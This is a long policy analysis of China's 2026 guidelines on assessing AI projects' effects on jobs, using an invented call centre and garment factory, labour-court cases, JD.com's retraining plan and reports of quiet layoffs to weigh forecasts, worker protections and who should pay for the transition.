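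Citi presents the number as a prediction, not a count of jobs already lost. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) describes a survey of 1,800 people in China and concludes that little of the predicted displacement has happened so far, mainly because people use AI for their own purposes more than their employers use it. The survey covered users of consumer AI products, so it is better evidence about their habits than about dismissals, and it might not identify people who had already lost a job to AI.

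Even a perfect national estimate would be a poor guide to a single project's effect on jobs. If an assessor applied Citi's 9.6 per cent to the call centre, the forecast would be 96 job losses, but the project removes 450 posts. The national average includes farmers, nurses and bricklayers, as well as employers that will never buy such a system. It also has no date for the job losses, but the call centre's result depends heavily on whether the rollout takes six months or two years.

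National forecasters must guess how many employers will adopt AI, but a company that applies to run a particular project has already decided to adopt it, so the assessor only has to estimate how far and how fast. Chinese figures on adoption vary widely and use different definitions. According to Li and Wang, the 2024 national economic census found that about 20 per cent of firms used AI, and a study based on job advertisements found that about 25 per cent of listed companies used generative AI by the end of 2025. Chan and Fu cite figures from the market-research firm IDC in which the share of industrial firms that said they used AI models and agents rose from 9.6 per cent in 2024 to 47.5 per cent in 2025.

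### What happened to jobs in China after earlier adoption

Studies of actual adoption are more useful to an assessor than exposure figures, and their results are more mixed than those figures suggest. According to Li and Wang, most Chinese research on industrial robots finds that adopting them doesn't necessarily reduce a firm's total employment. Robots lower the firm's costs, so it wins more orders and may end up hiring more people than before. Employment shifts from routine jobs to less routine ones.

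This is good news for workers at firms that buy robots, but there are two reasons not to apply it directly to the garment factory that wants to replace 400 people. Firms that adopt new technology are often already richer and better managed, so they might have grown anyway. Some of their new orders may also come from competitors, who then have to lay people off. If the factory and a competitor are in the same town, an assessor who counted the extra orders as growth in demand would overlook the jobs lost at the competitor.

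The net effect on jobs also looks positive for AI before ChatGPT. Hu and colleagues (2026) combined online job advertisements with patents and estimated that AI added a net total of about 1.137 million posts between 2016 and 2021, or 2.6 per cent of the new posts on the recruitment platform. They found that the gains from AI helping people with their work and creating new tasks outweighed the losses from AI replacing work. However, job advertisements don't show how many people firms let go. The study also ends before generative AI could converse adequately with customers, so it is weak evidence about a call centre in 2026.

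Later studies are less encouraging. Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan (2026) examined more than five million advertisements for part-time work from July 2022 to June 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's release. Daily pay in gig work highly exposed to AI, such as translation, writing, design and programming, fell by about 19.9 per cent on average. Zhang and Jiang attribute the fall to weaker demand from companies, not to an increase in freelancers. The study covers only the first few months after the release, but it supports the case for estimating lost income as well as lost jobs.

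AI may also change the kinds of jobs that remain. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that when exposure to AI rose by one standard deviation, the share of flexible workers in a company's demand for labour rose by 1.13 percentage points. The likely reason is that temporary workers with AI tools can do the work of some low-paid full-time staff for less money. An assessor should therefore ask what contracts the call centre's remaining 550 people will have. If 200 of them become temporary workers, the number of jobs doesn't change, but those 200 jobs become less secure.

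The ShanghaiTech University researchers, who have the most recent data, found a correlation of −0.47 across 1,043 occupations between an occupation's exposure in late 2023 and the later change in its share of job advertisements. More exposed occupations tended to lose share, but exposure accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in these changes. The researchers estimate that employers posted about 13.59 million fewer advertisements than they would have if the more exposed occupations had followed the same trend as the least exposed ones. Advertisements for low-paid jobs and for people with one to three years of experience fell the most.

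The university's researchers caution that online advertisements overrepresent office jobs and big cities, that they don't measure national employment, and that the correlation doesn't prove AI caused the decline. Other factors also reduce hiring. Global Neighbours' *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China* cites data from the recruitment platform Zhaopin showing that demand for customer-service staff was 23 per cent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but it describes falling revenue and the slow economy as the main pressures behind layoffs. An assessor would have to separate these influences to avoid counting job cuts that a struggling call centre would have made anyway as effects of the AI project.

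The same data show that employers also reorganised tasks into new combinations. Yicai's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market* puts the resulting posts at about 21 million, or 18.6 per cent of recruitment. These are probably advertisements too, since 21 million is roughly that share of the 116 million distinct advertisements in the database. The new posts can't simply offset the missing 13.59 million, because a customer-service agent in a small town may not be able to do any of the new jobs.

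The researchers found that AI had hardly any effect on job advertisements in 2024, but that demand fell sharply in 2025, by more than exposure alone would suggest, and partly recovered in 2026. An assessment based on 2024 data would therefore have been far too optimistic, and one based on 2025 data would probably have been too pessimistic.

### Where could displaced workers go?

The company knows least about the last of the seven inputs. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who leave the call centre without a job find another within six months. At the end of that period, 20 people would still be out of work under the slow rollout and about 122 under the fast one. The 60 per cent might be too high for the fast rollout, because 304 people with similar skills would be looking for work in the same town at the same time.

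The jobs that displaced workers would most naturally try next are also under pressure. A customer-service agent might apply to be an administrative, sales or personnel assistant, but ShanghaiTech's researchers put all three in the same high-pressure group, and those jobs' shares of advertisements fell. The ILO found a similar pattern in the United States, where highly exposed office jobs require overlapping skills and workers often move between them. When one of these occupations shrinks, its workers compete for places in the others. An assessor who counted only a town's office vacancies could easily overestimate displaced workers' chances of finding new jobs.

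Entry requirements may also be rising. Yu and colleagues (2026), whose study Li and Wang summarise, analysed about 1.62 million matches between jobs and applicants from January 2021 to July 2025. After large language models arrived, the fit between applicants and jobs improved somewhat in highly exposed occupations, but employers also asked for more skills and education. These changes help a well-qualified graduate more than a 45-year-old agent who left school at 16.

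Food delivery's share of job advertisements rose by 1.61 percentage points, and its average advertised pay was about 7,900 yuan, compared with 7,000 yuan for customer service. A call-centre worker who became a delivery rider would count as re-employed at higher pay, but the work is physically harder and often lacks a regular employment contract. The assessment should therefore consider what kind of work people are likely to find as well as how soon.

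### What the planned monitoring and survey could add

Two other tasks in the guidelines could eventually supply better numbers. Under task 16, departments are to share data and build joint models to monitor and analyse jobs by region and industry, so that officials notice risks earlier. The special survey in task 17 is to track how widely organisations use AI, which posts AI creates or replaces, and how demand for skills changes.

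The General Office did not link either task to point 7. It did not specify who will answer the survey, how often it will take place, or whether project assessors may use the data. Access to the data could help assessors considerably. If the survey covered 200 call centres that had already installed AI, for example, an assessor could see whether such systems typically take over 20 or 50 per cent of the work, and ask an applicant with an unusually low forecast to explain it.

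Regional models could help predict where displaced workers will go. Employment services know which vacancies are open, and social-insurance records show when someone leaves one insured job and starts another. Combining these data could show how long former clerks in a given city usually take to find work. Officials could also add up the job losses from separate projects, for example if ten companies each plan to cut 50 clerks in the same year. Social-insurance records would be much less useful for gig workers, many of whom have no employer to register them.

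The survey's usefulness will depend on its questions. Li and Wang point out that managers may exaggerate their use of AI because it makes a company look advanced, while ordinary staff may not know what other departments use. Managers also have a reason to understate how many posts AI has replaced. Li and Wang would prefer to link surveys with job advertisements, software records and official employment data, so that researchers can follow the same companies before and after they adopt AI. Task 16 could make this possible if departments share their data, but Chinese agencies, like agencies elsewhere, may be reluctant to do so.

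Linked data would also let officials check old forecasts. If the call centre predicted 550 remaining posts and had 480 two years later, the next assessor would know to be more sceptical about similar projects. The comparison would take little work once the payroll data were available. A single follow-up couldn't show whether AI or a lost contract caused the difference, but a hundred would give a fair idea of how far off applicants' forecasts tend to be.

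None of this will be ready for the first assessments. A survey that starts in 2027 can't measure change until it has run at least twice, and the companies in it need time to complete their rollouts. Until then, assessors will have to rely mostly on the applicant's payroll, its timetable and any trial it has run.

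## What happens to workers when a project threatens many jobs?

When an AI project threatens many jobs, officials have to help the workers find new ones, but the workers gain no new rights against their employer. The General Office only encourages companies to warn workers early and help them move, and it set aside no money for this. Someone who loses a job to AI has stronger protection under the Labour Contract Law, which courts and arbitrators have already applied to several such dismissals.

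The relevant measures are in points 6, 7, 12 and 18 of the guidelines.

| Measure | Who has to act | Force | What the General Office left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution about AI in labour-intensive industries (point 6) | Officials | Instruction | Which industries, and how fast is too fast |
| Unemployment buffer period (point 6) | Companies | Encouragement | Length of notice, pay, who funds it |
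| Support for people changing jobs (point 7) | "Relevant departments" | Instruction | Which departments, what support, what budget |
| Guidance, training, placement and start-up help (point 12) | Officials | Instruction, within existing rules | How a worker shows that AI took the job |
| Unemployment insurance (point 12) | Officials | Instruction, within existing rules | Little, since older rules set the conditions |
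| Plans for large-scale unemployment (point 18) | Officials | Instruction | What sets a plan in motion |

### Help from officials

The duty of support in point 7 covers only market-access projects that may cause a relatively large shock. Taxi drivers who lose fares to a licensed driverless fleet therefore come under point 7, while the 400 people leaving the garment factory have to rely on point 12. The duty doesn't depend on the result of the assessment, and point 7 has no "high risk" grade that could trigger it.

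Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang, had assessed the employment effects of 13 major projects by the end of November 2025, according to Beijing News's *国务院部署应对AI替岗，劳动者转型能获得什么政策支持？* (2026), a rare published figure for a local scheme. Developers assessed their own projects first, and the human-resources department then made its own assessment. One project needed AI data-modelling specialists who would have to come from elsewhere, so the department began working with other offices on training. The county also put a platform for running a virtual power plant on hold, partly because it would do too little for local employment. These cases show that an assessment can change a decision, but both findings were about the jobs a project would bring, not about workers who stood to lose theirs.

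Under point 12, officials are to give displaced workers career guidance, training, job recommendations and help with starting a business, and to pay unemployment insurance on time and in full. Both instructions contain the phrase "according to the rules" (按规定), so officials will apply the existing conditions and rates. The help is for "eligible" workers whom AI has displaced, but the General Office didn't explain how anyone would prove that AI was the cause. Employers have reason to cite a different cause, since AI is a weak legal ground for dismissal. A project assessment that listed the affected posts could settle whether AI was the cause, if the office handling the training was allowed to see it.

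Workers can draw unemployment insurance only if they have paid in for at least a year, lost their job involuntarily, and registered as unemployed and looking for work. The fund then also pays their health-insurance contributions. The benefit lasts up to two years, depending on how long the worker paid in, but national rules keep it below the local minimum wage. Unemployment insurance also does little for self-employed drivers, who usually have no employer paying in for them.

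Under point 18, officials are to bring AI into the existing system for preventing large-scale unemployment, draw up contingency plans, and respond jointly to labour-relations risks, which presumably include mass disputes and protests. The General Office did not connect these measures to the assessment of individual projects. Cutting 450 posts at one call centre would hardly count as large-scale unemployment in Shanghai, but the same cuts at fifty call centres in one province might, and officials would notice the total only if someone added the forecasts together.

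### Slower adoption and the buffer period

Point 6 of the guidelines calls for caution in labour-intensive industries, but in the Yicai text this call has no grammatical subject. Since the document is addressed to governments and ministries, the call is best read as an instruction to them to control the scope, force and pace of AI adoption and reduce the shock to workers "as far as possible". They can do this through subsidies, pilot zones and their own purchases. A factory owner who installs robots quickly at private expense doesn't breach point 6.

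Jiangsu province had already gone a little further in September, when it told officials to explore minimum levels of human participation in labour-intensive industries and an unemployment buffer period, Beijing News reports. It hasn't published a figure for the minimum. A fixed minimum, such as requiring people to do 30 per cent of the work on a sewing line, would be much easier to check than a general call for caution, but it might also preserve jobs that nobody would otherwise pay for.

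The guidelines only encourage companies to "explore establishing" an unemployment buffer period (失业缓冲期) for when they introduce AI on a large scale. They set no minimum notice period and no rules on pay. The buffer period had not appeared in a national policy document before October, according to Economic Daily's *AI时代如何平衡创新和就业* (2026).

Article 40 of the Labour Contract Law already requires employers to give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay for some dismissals. A 30-day buffer would add little unless it included training or a real chance of another post. Beijing News describes a subtitle translator in Guangdong, surnamed Guo, whose employer gave all her work to AI. She negotiated a month in which she could keep working while she looked for another job, but the arrangement did not include a new post.

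At the 2025 Two Sessions, Liu Qingfeng, who heads the AI company iFLYTEK, proposed a longer grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs, along with special insurance against losing a job to AI, according to Stephen G. in *China on AI Job Loss*. A grace period is fairly cheap if people carry on with their normal work while the company tests the new system, but if the AI already does the work, the company pays them to do nothing or to train. In the invented call centre with the six-month rollout, about 304 people still needed jobs elsewhere. Keeping them for another six months at 7,000 yuan a month would cost nearly 12.8 million yuan, before any training.

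Liang Zheng, a professor of public management at Tsinghua University, told Beijing News that companies should train people for other work while they introduce AI. This seems the most sensible approach, because the workers are still earning and the company still knows which posts it will need to fill. It also requires the company to admit early that jobs will disappear, which many managers would rather avoid.

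### Three workers who won

In Hangzhou, a man surnamed Zhou earned 25,000 yuan a month supervising quality checks on the answers of large language models. When AI took over the work, his employer offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused it. An arbitration panel and two courts found the dismissal unlawful, and he was awarded more than 260,000 yuan, a little less than a year's salary. According to Pak (2026), in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, the appeal court also considered the 40 per cent pay cut too large for the offer to be a reasonable alternative. Zhang Ying adds that more than a year later Zhou hadn't found a comparable job.

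The Guangzhou case concerned a graphic designer surnamed Wei, who had worked for a technology company for more than three years. The company abolished his post, arguing that AI could do the work, and created new posts for designers who handle whole projects. It paid him about 41,000 yuan, including a month's pay in place of notice, and the courts ordered it to pay about 35,000 more. Southern Metropolis Daily's *“岗位被AI取代”不是违法解雇的挡箭牌！广州法院判了* (2026) reports that the company lost because it still needed designers, couldn't show that it had offered Wei training, had no proof of its claim that it had discussed one of the new posts with him, and had negotiated only his severance.

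The Beijing worker, surnamed Liu, had collected map data by hand since 2009. His employer switched to automated collection in early 2024, closed his department and dismissed him at the end of the year. He won at arbitration, and two courts upheld the result, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Stephen G. puts the compensation at 791,815 yuan. The sum is much larger than Wei's mainly because Liu had worked there for about 15 years. Severance is normally a month's pay for each year of service, and an unlawful dismissal doubles it.

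All three employers relied on Article 40(3), which allows dismissal if a "major change in the objective circumstances" behind the contract makes it impossible to perform and the two sides can't agree on a new one. Guidance from Beijing's high court and arbitration commission defines this as a change that neither side could foresee when they signed. The change must also prevent them from carrying out the main terms, or make that so expensive that it would be plainly unfair. Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确：构成违法解除* (2025) lists typical examples, such as natural disasters and relocations forced by a change in law or policy. Adopting AI did not qualify because the company chose to do it.

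This reasoning is open to challenge. The Guangzhou judge's own examples of major changes include relocations, mergers and transfers of assets, which companies often choose too. The Labour Contract Law doesn't specify whether technological change can count as a major change. The judge said that AI replacement "cannot be generalised" (不能一概而论) and could qualify if it had become irresistible and unforeseeable in a particular trade, beyond the employer's reasonable control. An employer might try this argument where AI has eliminated demand for a whole service, but the longer AI is in general use, the harder it will be to call its effects unforeseeable.

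The rulings don't bind courts elsewhere, though a Beijing lawyer told Stephen G. that the Beijing case would serve as a local reference and could influence other provinces. The rulings also may not deter employers much. Wei's notice payment implies a salary of about 8,000 yuan a month, so the extra 35,000 yuan the company paid was less than five months' salary. Companies can also conceal the reason for a dismissal.

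The cases also don't rule out mass layoffs. Article 41 sets the procedure for them and lists "major technological innovation" among the permitted grounds. Before laying anyone off, the employer must try to change the workers' contracts, give notice, and report its plan to the labour authorities, but it doesn't need their approval. A garment factory that follows these steps could have a better legal case for laying off 400 people than Wei's employer had for dismissing one worker. None of the three decisions settles whether ordinary AI software counts as "major" innovation.

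### Why a favourable assessment wouldn't justify a dismissal

Suppose the city assesses the call centre's project, finds the risk to jobs acceptable and lets it go ahead. If the company then dismisses an agent, showing the assessment to the arbitrators would probably not help its case. The assessors looked at the project's effect on jobs in general, but the arbitrators have to decide whether this agent's contract had become impossible to perform and whether the company seriously tried to change it. The guidelines rank below the Labour Contract Law, so Point 7 can't alter it.

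The assessment might even hurt the company, which could hardly call the change unforeseeable in December after forecasting in March that 450 posts would go. Official approval also doesn't force the company to go ahead with the project, so adopting the AI system remains its own choice. A government order to automate, for example in a dangerous mine, would give an employer a stronger argument, because Beijing's guidance covers changes forced by policy.

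An unfavourable assessment wouldn't make a dismissal unlawful. If the company had met all the conditions for redundancies under Article 41, workers would need other grounds to challenge their dismissal.

### JD.com's 700,000 workers

The online retailer JD.com has made the most ambitious promise to workers. In May 2026 its founder, Liu Qiangdong, said in an internal speech that the company "will not fire a single front-line worker replaced by machines" (The Star, *JD.com founder vows to protect Chinese jobs from AI and robots*, 2026). In a speech on 21 June, he presented a "Nirvana Plan" for its 700,000 couriers and other front-line staff. He expects robots to take over deliveries eventually, and JD has signed up about 120 schools to teach the workers skills such as robot maintenance (TechNode, *JD.com founder says delivery workers will no longer be needed in future*, 2026).

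Zhang Ying compares the 700,000 workers with about 10,000 robot-maintenance posts, or one post for every 70 workers. The 700,000 figure is sound, since it comes from Liu Qiangdong himself, but the 10,000 seems to come from a hiring plan. Workers' Daily, in *当未来机器人送货时，蓝领工人何去何从？* (2026), reported in July that JD wanted to recruit more than 10,000 robot-repair staff over three years. JD did not present this target as the most it could ever employ.

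JD later announced a much larger number, promising in August to create more than 100,000 jobs for robot-repair engineers within five years (Cheng Zijiao, 2026, *未来5年，京东将创造超10万个机器人维修工程师就业岗位*). That is about one job for every seven front-line workers. But the repair network is to cover more than 100 countries, so many of the jobs may be abroad, and JD hasn't promised to reserve them for its couriers. Even if current workers filled all of them, about 600,000 people would need other work.

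Neither ratio is a forecast of unemployment. Wang Xiaojuan (2026), in *京东70万蓝领的涅槃账本*, expects people and robots to share the work for the next five to ten years, because robots are expensive and struggle in places such as old apartment blocks without lifts. Over that period many couriers would retire or leave anyway. Wang is more sceptical about the retraining, because couriers are good at physical work and know their routes, whereas repairing robots takes some knowledge of mechanics and electronics. Wang thinks the training may identify a minority who can make the change, but can't be a solution for all 700,000.

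The first course, which JD's logistics arm began organising in June, took only a few dozen couriers, warehouse workers and quality inspectors off their normal jobs for several weeks. Those who completed it and qualified are already working as repair engineers, according to 凤凰网科技's *京东快递员转型机器人维修 未来5年将创造超10万个相关岗位* (2026). JD has more than 80 robot bases for practical training. If each trained 50 people at a time, six times a year, the company would need about 29 years to train everyone.

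JD says it has also moved several thousand customer-service staff into new roles over the past two years. Beijing News describes one of them, Yuchen, who spent nearly ten years answering customers and now corrects the company's AI when it answers badly. His experience was directly useful in the new job. Couriers who move to repair workshops usually won't have that advantage, so his success is little evidence of how well the Nirvana Plan will work.

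### Who pays for the transition?

JD is one of China's richest employers, but by late July it hadn't disclosed how long its training courses would last or what workers would earn during them. Workers' Daily reports that JD is spending 200 million yuan this year to broaden the skills of more than 10,000 service engineers, or up to 20,000 yuan each. At 20,000 yuan per person, training 700,000 people would cost about 14 billion yuan, which may not include their wages. A garment factory with thin margins couldn't afford to spend that much on training.

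Companies that avoid heavy layoffs can get back part of their unemployment-insurance contributions and spend the money on retraining. The human-resources ministry's 2025 notice capped these refunds at 30 per cent of the previous year's contributions for large companies and 60 per cent for smaller ones. If the garment factory's 1,000 workers earn 6,000 yuan a month and contributions are 1 per cent of pay, it could get back at most 432,000 yuan, or 1,080 yuan for each of the 400 workers it no longer needs. If it then dismissed all 400, it would have cut far too many jobs to qualify for a refund the next year.

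The June employment plan also includes 10 million subsidised training places a year, according to Zhang Ying, but people displaced by AI will share them with everyone else who needs training.

The state paid far more when it closed coal mines. Stephen G. writes that the central government committed 100 billion yuan between 2016 and 2020 to support an estimated 1.3 million displaced miners, about 77,000 yuan per person, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. Many local governments are now deep in debt, and some struggle to pay their staff. The state also had a clearer responsibility to the miners because it had ordered the cuts in coal capacity, whereas it promotes AI but leaves most of the decisions to companies.

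Zhang Ying argues that companies should pay because they keep the gains from AI while workers and the public bear the losses from unemployment and outdated skills, much as neighbours suffer from a factory's pollution. Lü Guoquan of the national trade union federation cited foreign models for this at the Two Sessions, including a levy of 0.5 to 3 per cent to fund unemployment benefits and a rule that companies spend part of their savings from automation on training. The General Office adopted neither idea. Either would raise money without relying on local budgets, but a levy would make AI more expensive for companies that use it to expand and hire, and officials would have to decide which savings came from AI.

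## Will the assessments protect jobs, and what might they cost?

The assessments will probably save few jobs outright, and their most likely benefit is giving officials more time to respond. If officials learn early that an automated port or taxi fleet will displace hundreds of people, they can ask for a slower rollout or start retraining before anyone loses work. The costs should also be modest, because few AI projects go through a review at which officials could ask about jobs. Nobody can check either prediction yet, since no ministry or province appears to have published a completed assessment under point 7 as of early December 2026.

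### The case for asking early

Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is among the best-known advocates of early preparation. At a finance conference in October, he said AI's effect on jobs hadn't yet appeared in national statistics, although employers were already hiring fewer novice programmers. He called the present a "brief quiet period" (短暂的安静期), according to China Youth Daily's *“短暂的安静期”，政策应对最好的窗口期* (2026), and urged officials to use it to prepare.

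His reason is that people can lose their jobs well before the gains that might pay for new ones arrive. A company can cut staff as soon as AI takes over one step of its work, but the business as a whole may not become more productive until it has reorganised all the other steps. Labour markets did adjust to earlier technologies, but Cai argues that "we can't afford to wait" (我们等不起) for this, because waiting hurts workers and takes too long.

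Job loss can also do lasting harm. In a November column, *防止出现人工智能的“经济奇点”* (2026), Cai cites the American economist Louis Jacobson and colleagues, who found that long-serving workers usually suffer large, persistent income losses after losing a job. They studied American workers long before generative AI, but a 50-year-old Chinese dockworker whose skills suit only one port could easily face the same problem.

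The invented call centre loses 450 posts whether the rollout takes two years or six months, but the slower rollout leaves 50 people to place elsewhere and the faster one leaves about 304. An official who saw both timetables during a review could ask for the slower one, or for training to begin while the agents still had their jobs. After the dismissals, officials could only pay benefits and help people look for work.

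An assessment also makes a company consider costs that don't appear in its accounts, such as the workers' lost income and their unemployment benefits. The trade union newspaper Workers' Daily argued in June that decisions to adopt AI solely to cut labour "should not be left entirely to market forces", according to Bloomberg's *AI Sparks Alarm in China With Call to Protect Worker Rights* (2026). Point 7 requires someone to write these costs down, but it doesn't make the company pay any of them.

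Chinese officials make the case in more general terms. *China to launch initiative to boost employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that Li Zhong, a vice minister of human resources and social security, promised in October that China would actively address AI's impact on employment while developing the technology responsibly.

Supporting early preparation isn't quite the same as supporting point 7. Cai puts more weight on broad social insurance because he expects it to become harder to tell whether someone lost a job through personal circumstances or a wider shock. That would be a problem for point 7's assessments, which have to trace job losses to a single project.

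A comment article in Beijing Daily, *应对人工智能就业冲击务必要“早一步”* (2026), uses the Collingridge dilemma to argue that officials should act now. The dilemma is that a new technology's effects on society are hard to foresee, but by the time they are plain, the technology is hard to control. This also means that the earliest assessments will be the least accurate, which is a good reason to repeat them during the rollout, although Point 7 doesn't require that.

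The danger may also be smaller than many people fear. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed 8,000 firms in 14 countries this year. China Youth Daily reports that 11 per cent of the firms that had adopted AI had cut jobs, and that only 9 per cent of those cuts were due to AI. That is about 1 per cent of adopters. The result fits the view that the threat is exaggerated, but it fits Cai's quiet period equally well.

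### Jobs that no reviewer will see

Companies don't need an official review to use AI to write code, draft advertisements or answer email. In the "AI+" opinion, the State Council encouraged faster adoption "across virtually every industry and segment of society", in the words of Georgetown's introduction to its translation. Most of that adoption will happen inside companies that never submit an AI project for review, so the stronger duty in point 7 will cover almost none of it.

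The assessments may also protect the wrong people. Cai thinks AI differs from earlier technologies because it starts by replacing relatively skilled workers, who can then only move down to less skilled work. The fall in hiring of new programmers is an early sign. But the projects most likely to face an assessment alongside review are driverless taxis and automated ports, which threaten drivers and dockworkers. Assessing those projects would not help young people who can't find a first job in software.

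The best reply is that reviews tend to cover the projects whose effects are most concentrated. A fleet of 500 driverless taxis takes fares from one occupation in one city, where the drivers know each other and have few alternatives. When 500 office posts are lost across fifty firms, the people who held them don't all compete for the same vacancies, and a retraining course for them would be harder to organise. The last sentence of point 7 also allows officials to assess projects in other fields if they choose to.

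Some proposals would restrict companies without any review. Stephen G. reports that the foreign models the trade union official Lü Guoquan cited at the Two Sessions also included stopping a firm from replacing more than 30 per cent of the workers in a single position. Such a cap would apply directly to the call centre's plan to eliminate 45 per cent of its posts. It would also stop changes that harm nobody, such as when most of the staff are about to retire. A firm could avoid the cap by merging the position with others, so that the 30 per cent applied to a larger group.

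For office workers, then, the objection is mostly right. Unemployment insurance and the courts will probably matter more to them than point 7.

### Quiet layoffs

Companies can also cut staff in ways an assessor wouldn't notice. In June 2026 Reuters reported that nine workers in technology, entertainment, advertising and other industries had described small layoffs intended to avoid the government's attention. The Daily Herald published a fuller version of the report, *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption*.

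One of the nine, a 26-year-old contractor in Hangzhou surnamed Liu, worked for a large internet company that told staff to use AI tools, including an agent called OpenClaw. In March the company quietly began to dismiss contractors, and it reduced graduate hiring. Liu said that once people had written all their workflows into OpenClaw, "they can basically be fired". She didn't know how many contractors the company had dismissed.

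A producer of micro dramas, very short serials made for phones, described faster job cuts. Her production department had 30 to 40 people, but after the studio switched to AI-generated actors and sets, each group shrank to about ten, with only two people left to film live action. She lost her job in February. At another company, a data engineer's manager ranked employees by how much AI they used and planned to count the ranking toward performance reviews and promotions. An employer could later cite such a ranking to dismiss someone without mentioning replacement by AI.

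Accounts from nine people, most of them anonymous, can't show how common this is. Reuters also overstated the legal pressure by reporting that companies need government approval to cut more than 10 per cent of staff, when the Labour Contract Law requires them only to consult and report their plan. But Stephen G. independently describes Chinese firms getting round job protection through attrition, short-term contracts and labour dispatch, in which an agency formally employs the worker. An assessor who looked only at the internet company's own payroll would not count Liu.

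When a call centre shrinks by not replacing people who leave, fewer agents face dismissal, which is what an official would hope for from a slower rollout. A senior manager at a large financial-technology company told Reuters that private firms must "make room for some level of inefficiency" to avoid mass layoffs. If that is typical, political pressure is already keeping some people in work. The most exposed are workers whom a firm can drop without a formal dismissal and graduates whom it never hires.

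### Why honesty could be expensive

Zhang Ying identifies a related problem, which may be the most serious one for point 7. The more rigid the rules, the more hidden the evasion (规则越刚性，规避越隐蔽), as Zhang writes in a heading. A company that openly attributes job cuts to AI weakens its position in court, as the Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Beijing cases showed. It has a better chance if it blames the same cuts on poor performance, a reorganisation or a shrinking business. Courts then mainly check whether it followed the correct procedure.

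The assessment could strengthen the incentive. Suppose two call centres each expect to lose 450 posts. One reports the full number, so officials ask about its timetable and training budget, and dismissed agents later use the forecast against it. The other describes its system as an assistant for existing staff, forecasts no job losses and passes the review in a week. If officials never compare the forecasts with what happened, the second company has made the better choice, and its competitors will copy it.

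Officials could reduce this advantage by checking old forecasts against social-insurance records. Agency workers wouldn't appear under the call centre's name, so officials would also have to check the records of its main labour suppliers.

Another option is to reward candour, for example by giving training subsidies only to companies that had forecast the losses. A rule that kept forecasts out of court would encourage honesty more, but it would take useful evidence away from the workers the policy is meant to help. Training subsidies seem the better choice, if local governments can fund them.

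Forbidding the cuts is unlikely to work. *AI浪潮下，一些大厂产生降本裁员“冲动”？* (2026) reports that Cai told a Chinese business news site in June that compulsion could hardly stop companies from laying people off to save money. Bloomberg reports that the government has nevertheless begun to warn employers, especially technology companies, not to cut jobs as they adopt AI. Such informal warnings may save some jobs, but they also give companies another reason to keep quiet about AI.

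### Officials with a number to reach

The officials who are supposed to look for job losses also have to promote AI. They have to help meet the "AI+" opinion's national targets, which call for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Local governments have added their own targets. Chongqing's implementing plan, *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), calls for penetration above 70 per cent in 2026, a year earlier than the national target, and above 80 per cent in 2027. *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) also sets a target for the city's core AI industry to exceed 250 billion yuan by 2030.

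A Chongqing official who delays an AI project to protect jobs makes these targets harder to reach and may drive an investor to another city. Point 7 doesn't require any number of assessments or any reduction in job losses, so an official who assesses nothing misses no target. Chongqing was ahead of the country on this subject too in 2020, when it told officials to judge the unemployment risk of major projects, but it didn't set a numerical target for doing so.

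The conflict is older than AI. Stephen G. cites the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who argued in a book on Chinese labour protests that local officials have to build an economy that suits business while also enforcing the central government's labour laws. Lee saw this as a structural cause of labour-rights violations, rather than the fault of a few bad officials. On that view, the assessor's instructions matter less than who the assessor works for, and a city that wants an investor will tend to get a reassuring forecast.

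The conflict may be less severe for AI than it looks, because the "AI+" target measures how widely people and organisations use certain devices and applications. News reports often shorten it to "70 per cent AI adoption across key sectors", which sounds closer to automating 70 per cent of the economy. A hospital that gives every nurse an AI assistant raises the penetration rate without removing a post. A city can therefore meet its target and still object to a project that only replaces people. The 250-billion-yuan target is less flexible, because a larger AI industry needs customers.

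Local officials also have reasons to fear job losses. The central government watches unemployment closely, and a protest by taxi drivers could hurt an official's career more than missing a target for AI adoption. This fear best protects visible groups of workers and does little for contractors who are let go a few at a time.

### Could concern for jobs hold AI back?

In May, Ruby Scanlon, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argued that China may spread disruptive AI more slowly than Americans assume (Scanlon 2026, *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*). She argues that the Communist Party's claim to rule rests partly on rising living standards and that the Party fears protests and strikes, so local governments respond quickly to economic grievances. They may therefore retreat when AI visibly threatens many jobs.

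Her main example is Wuhan, where taxi drivers petitioned the city in 2024 to restrict Baidu's driverless taxis. The authorities then froze approvals for new vehicles and for expansion into other cities for several months. One industry representative also told her that Meituan, the food-delivery company, had limited its use of autonomous delivery vehicles because of government pressure to protect its couriers.

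The evidence supports a weaker version of the argument. The freeze came soon after a Baidu car hit a pedestrian, so safety may have been part of the reason. The freeze was also temporary, and by 2025 Baidu's service was operating on a large scale. The Meituan example depends on a single unnamed source. Scanlon argues that local officials listen, citing field experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36 per cent of queries and American ones 22 per cent, but answering a question is much easier than stopping a company. She leaves open whether the tension will slow AI.

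Scanlon wrote before the guidelines came out, and they give her argument only limited support. The stronger duty covers a small share of AI projects, and the General Office devoted much of the document to promoting AI. In the Chinese text, point 2 calls for simple, low-cost AI upgrades for small businesses. In September Beijing also rejected American calls to slow AI development, according to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026).

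Point 6 tells officials to watch the pace of AI in labour-intensive industries, and controlling that pace carefully will sometimes mean slowing it. Chinese commentators often say the aim is to help workers respond earlier, not to slow the technology, which is therefore a little too simple. Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, told Beijing Daily that workers can adapt if change is gradual, but that policy shouldn't obstruct AI innovation (*防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击*, 2026).

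### What a slower rollout costs

The call centre example gives a rough idea of the cost. If an agent costs 7,000 yuan a month and the 450 posts disappear at a steady rate, the two-year rollout keeps about 4,050 more months of paid work than the six-month one, at a cost of roughly 28 million yuan. About 254 fewer people need new jobs, so the cost is around 112,000 yuan, or 16 months' pay, for each person who no longer needs one.

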